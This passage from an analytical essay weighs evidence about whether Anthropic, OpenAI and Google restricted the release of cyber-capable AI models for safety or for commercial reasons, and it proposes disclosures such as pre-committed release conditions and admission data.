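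Accepting the order is also evidence. Under the same assumptions, 50% of companies acting on a finding would accept the order, as would 90% of the others. Learning that the company accepted it would lower the probability that the company was acting on a finding from 50% to about 36%.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Five pieces, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would together multiply the odds by about four. But a launch announcement, a list of famous partners and an offer of free credits usually come from the same plan, so counting them as three independent pieces of evidence would overstate their weight.

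Nobody knows the true percentages for real companies. The method is still useful because it makes both sides estimate how probable the same evidence would be if they were wrong.

### Project Glasswing

#### Timing and computing power

The public learned about Mythos in March, when Fortune found a draft blog post that Anthropic had unintentionally exposed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that the draft already contained a warning about models that could exploit flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic therefore wrote the warning before the leak. But the draft was for an announcement Anthropic was preparing, so it is weak evidence about motive.

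Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing. The listing could explain either haste or caution, because a company preparing to sell shares wants revenue from its best model but also has a strong reason to avoid causing a major cyberattack.

Some critics think Anthropic couldn't supply the model in April. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes a theory that Mythos was too expensive to run widely until the company signed large new computing deals. This is plausible, and the safety explanation could also be true. A shortage would explain why few people got the model, but not why Anthropic kept blocking cyber work after it had enough capacity to sell Fable 5 to the public.

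#### Credits, donations and prices

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in Glasswing credits for using its own model. That figure is the usage's sale price, and the usage may have cost Anthropic less to supply. If running the model costs half the list price, for example, the credits cost Anthropic at most $50 million. The credits also let partners build the model into their work before they had to pay for it. Once the credits run out, Anthropic charges participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview.

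A software company offering a free trial might do much the same, so the credits barely help distinguish risk reduction from commercial motives. The $4 million in donations is better evidence because Anthropic gets no usage of its model in return. It gave $2.5 million to two open-source security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. But the donations are only 4% of the value of the credits, and a large company could easily spend that much on publicity.

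#### Partners with a commercial interest

Amazon, a launch partner, is also Anthropic's main cloud provider and a financial backer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. A company choosing partners for commercial reasons would have included all three.

Anthropic's choice of partners whose software runs on billions of devices and supports much of the internet is weak evidence about its motive, because a company trying to protect the most people would have chosen them too. Better evidence would be which organisations Anthropic rejected, and whether any well-qualified defender lost its place to a bigger customer. The later expansion to water and power suppliers is modest evidence of risk reduction, because many of them would be unpromising customers for an expensive coding model.

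Anthropic had another commercial reason to offer a security programme. According to Nolan, shares in seven security companies fell 5% to 11% after the March leak, as investors worried that AI would replace the companies' products. If investors were right, the ability to find flaws was commercially valuable as well as dangerous.

#### The revenue Anthropic gave up

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who often covers AI risk, argued that withholding Mythos Preview was costly. He thought the model would probably push Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, which quotes him, replies that he gives no source for the figure and ignores the possibility that Anthropic was building excitement about a model that was not ready, ahead of its share offering.

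The essay is right about the figure, because revenue counts as forgone only if the company could have earned it, and Anthropic has not published its forecasts or spare capacity from that time. The suggestion that the model was not ready is only partly convincing. Mythos Preview worked well enough for partners to use it for weeks before the launch and for AISI to test it, but a model can work for 50 customers before the company can serve millions.

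#### After the restriction ended

Anthropic's conduct after April is more informative. It kept Mythos Preview restricted even though GPT-5.5 was on sale by May. A company interested only in sales would have had a strong reason to respond sooner, unless it lacked computing power.

Fable 5 also passed cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Penn describing the company as "deliberately more conservative", which meant some legitimate work would also go to the weaker model. This rerouting annoyed paying customers, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than the launch publicity. It is not conclusive, because a profit-seeking company might also reroute such requests to avoid lawsuits and scandal.

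Some of Fable 5's limits also protected Anthropic's business. It diverted requests connected with distillation, and it limited help with building other frontier models, at first without telling users. *Behold Mythos!* reports that after developers reacted angrily, Anthropic began telling users when a limit applied. These limits could serve either safety or competition, so they do little to distinguish the two motives.

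Anthropic's exit condition is the weakest part of its case. Anthropic never published a measure of how good its safeguards had to be, so outsiders could not check whether it had met the condition or relaxed it when it announced Fable 5.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak is openly a commercial product as well as a safety programme. OpenAI markets it to businesses as a "governed cyber defense stack" that combines its models with Codex Security and services from other companies. Telecompaper's *OpenAI expands in cybersecurity market with Daybreak partner programme* reports that OpenAI also works with security vendors to put its tools into their products. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* notes that OpenAI hopes the number of approved users will grow, a goal consistent with both safety and commercial motives.

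On 3 September, the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced $1 billion of help for organisations that protect essential services. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, this covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to its models and products. As with Anthropic's credits, the total does not show how much OpenAI will spend. A breakdown would be more useful, because training and technical support are more convincing evidence of risk reduction than credits alone. Defenders without security staff need that help, and it is expensive to provide.

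The start of OpenAI's trusted access programme is consistent with both risk reduction and commercial framing. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity, and began offering trusted access. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model rated High, so that rating could have led to the programme. But GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI had directly trained to find software flaws, and a company with such a model would naturally look for security customers.

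OpenAI's handling of Astra is better evidence. OpenAI had published the Critical threshold long before Astra existed, and it chose that classification although the test results left room to argue for High. It then delayed some work, even though the delay hurt the company. Those decisions are hard to explain as marketing for Daybreak, which OpenAI could have promoted without a Critical finding. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had also written in advance its standard for releasing a Critical model.

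The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, should count for little as evidence, because the government had asked for it. When an outside party may have caused a decision, we can infer little about whether the company would have made the same choice alone.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's release is the hardest of the three to interpret. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, describes real special treatment for defenders, who got a version that the public never received. But the public waited only thirteen days for its own version, and Google did not tie the restriction to a capability threshold or publish the test results that would end it.

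Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that the next stage of the release would begin with paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, with no date for a general launch. Companies often release new products in this order when computing power is scarce. The order is compatible with a safety motive, because paying accounts may be easier to identify, but Google would probably have done the same with a harmless model.

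Google gave a safety reason for the delay, and its monitoring and tests may have improved the guardrails during those thirteen days. eNCA notes that the launch also came a day after Google's chief executive and other technology leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. A visibly cautious release therefore had political value. Google used the same sequence for Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later. Following one procedure for every powerful model may protect people well, but that alone does not show that a particular finding changed a particular release.

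Google could settle much of this by publishing what it learned from the first testers. If they found a serious gap in the guardrails and Google postponed the public launch to fix it, that would be good evidence that the restricted stage served its stated purpose.

### What companies could publish

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how well they would distinguish between the two hypotheses about motive. The ranking would be different if the question were whether a plan lowered the risk, and repair counts would then be near the top.

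| Rank | Evidence | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A costly decision not to sell, with records of the demand and capacity at the time | Delays by Anthropic and OpenAI, but no published forecasts of the sales they gave up |
| 2 | Conditions for restricting and releasing a model, set before testing | OpenAI's published thresholds; no measurable release standard for Critical, and no cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy |
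| 3 | Outside review of the decision, including the alternatives | Reviews of some risk assessments, but apparently none of the commercial reasons for a restricted release |
| 4 | Admission and refusal data | Admission rules, but apparently no full figures on applications, refusals and reasons |
| 5 | Audited counts of working repairs | Anthropic's public record of its open-source scan and OpenAI's total of fixed findings, neither with a published independent audit |

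The strongest evidence of risk reduction is a costly refusal to release a model, because it is difficult to fake. The company would have to show that customers wanted the model and that it had the computing power to serve them. The refusal would be especially convincing after a rival had released a similar model, when waiting costs the most. Companies could publish their records of demand and computing capacity a year later, once the forecasts in them were no longer commercially sensitive.

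Setting conditions in advance takes less work and would help with every release. A company could publish a cryptographic hash of its conditions before testing, as Anthropic does for undisclosed flaws, and reveal the text afterwards. Outsiders could then check that the company had not rewritten the conditions to suit the result. This would still prove little if the conditions were vague.

Admission data could show whether the company prioritises defenders or customers. The most useful comparison is between applicants whose systems are equally important but who spend different amounts with the company. If a hospital supplier that buys nothing has the same chance of admission as one with a large contract, commercial favouritism is less likely. The data would also have to cover waiting times and withdrawn access, since a company can favour a customer without rejecting anyone else. The company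 could group applicants by sector to avoid naming them.

Repair counts are the weakest evidence of motive because a company selling a security product also wants its customers to fix flaws. Anthropic promised at Glasswing's launch to report within 90 days on what it had learned and what partners had fixed, and it published figures in May. An auditor could go further by sampling the reported repairs, checking that they work, and determining which ones needed the restricted model rather than a public one.

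#### What embedded evaluators may report

Outside evaluators now have better access to two of the companies. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

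These arrangements could provide the missing outside review, but only if evaluators can see how the company made its decision as well as test the model. Evaluators would need the release options that managers considered, the sales and computing forecasts for each, and any earlier plan that the finding changed. Much of that information is commercially confidential, so redactions could remove the details that matter most. An evaluator could still report, without disclosing any figures, whether the company originally planned a general release and whether it changed that plan after the test.

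Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. If that body also chose the participants, Anthropic would have less opportunity to favour its customers, and outsiders wouldn't have to guess at its motives as much.
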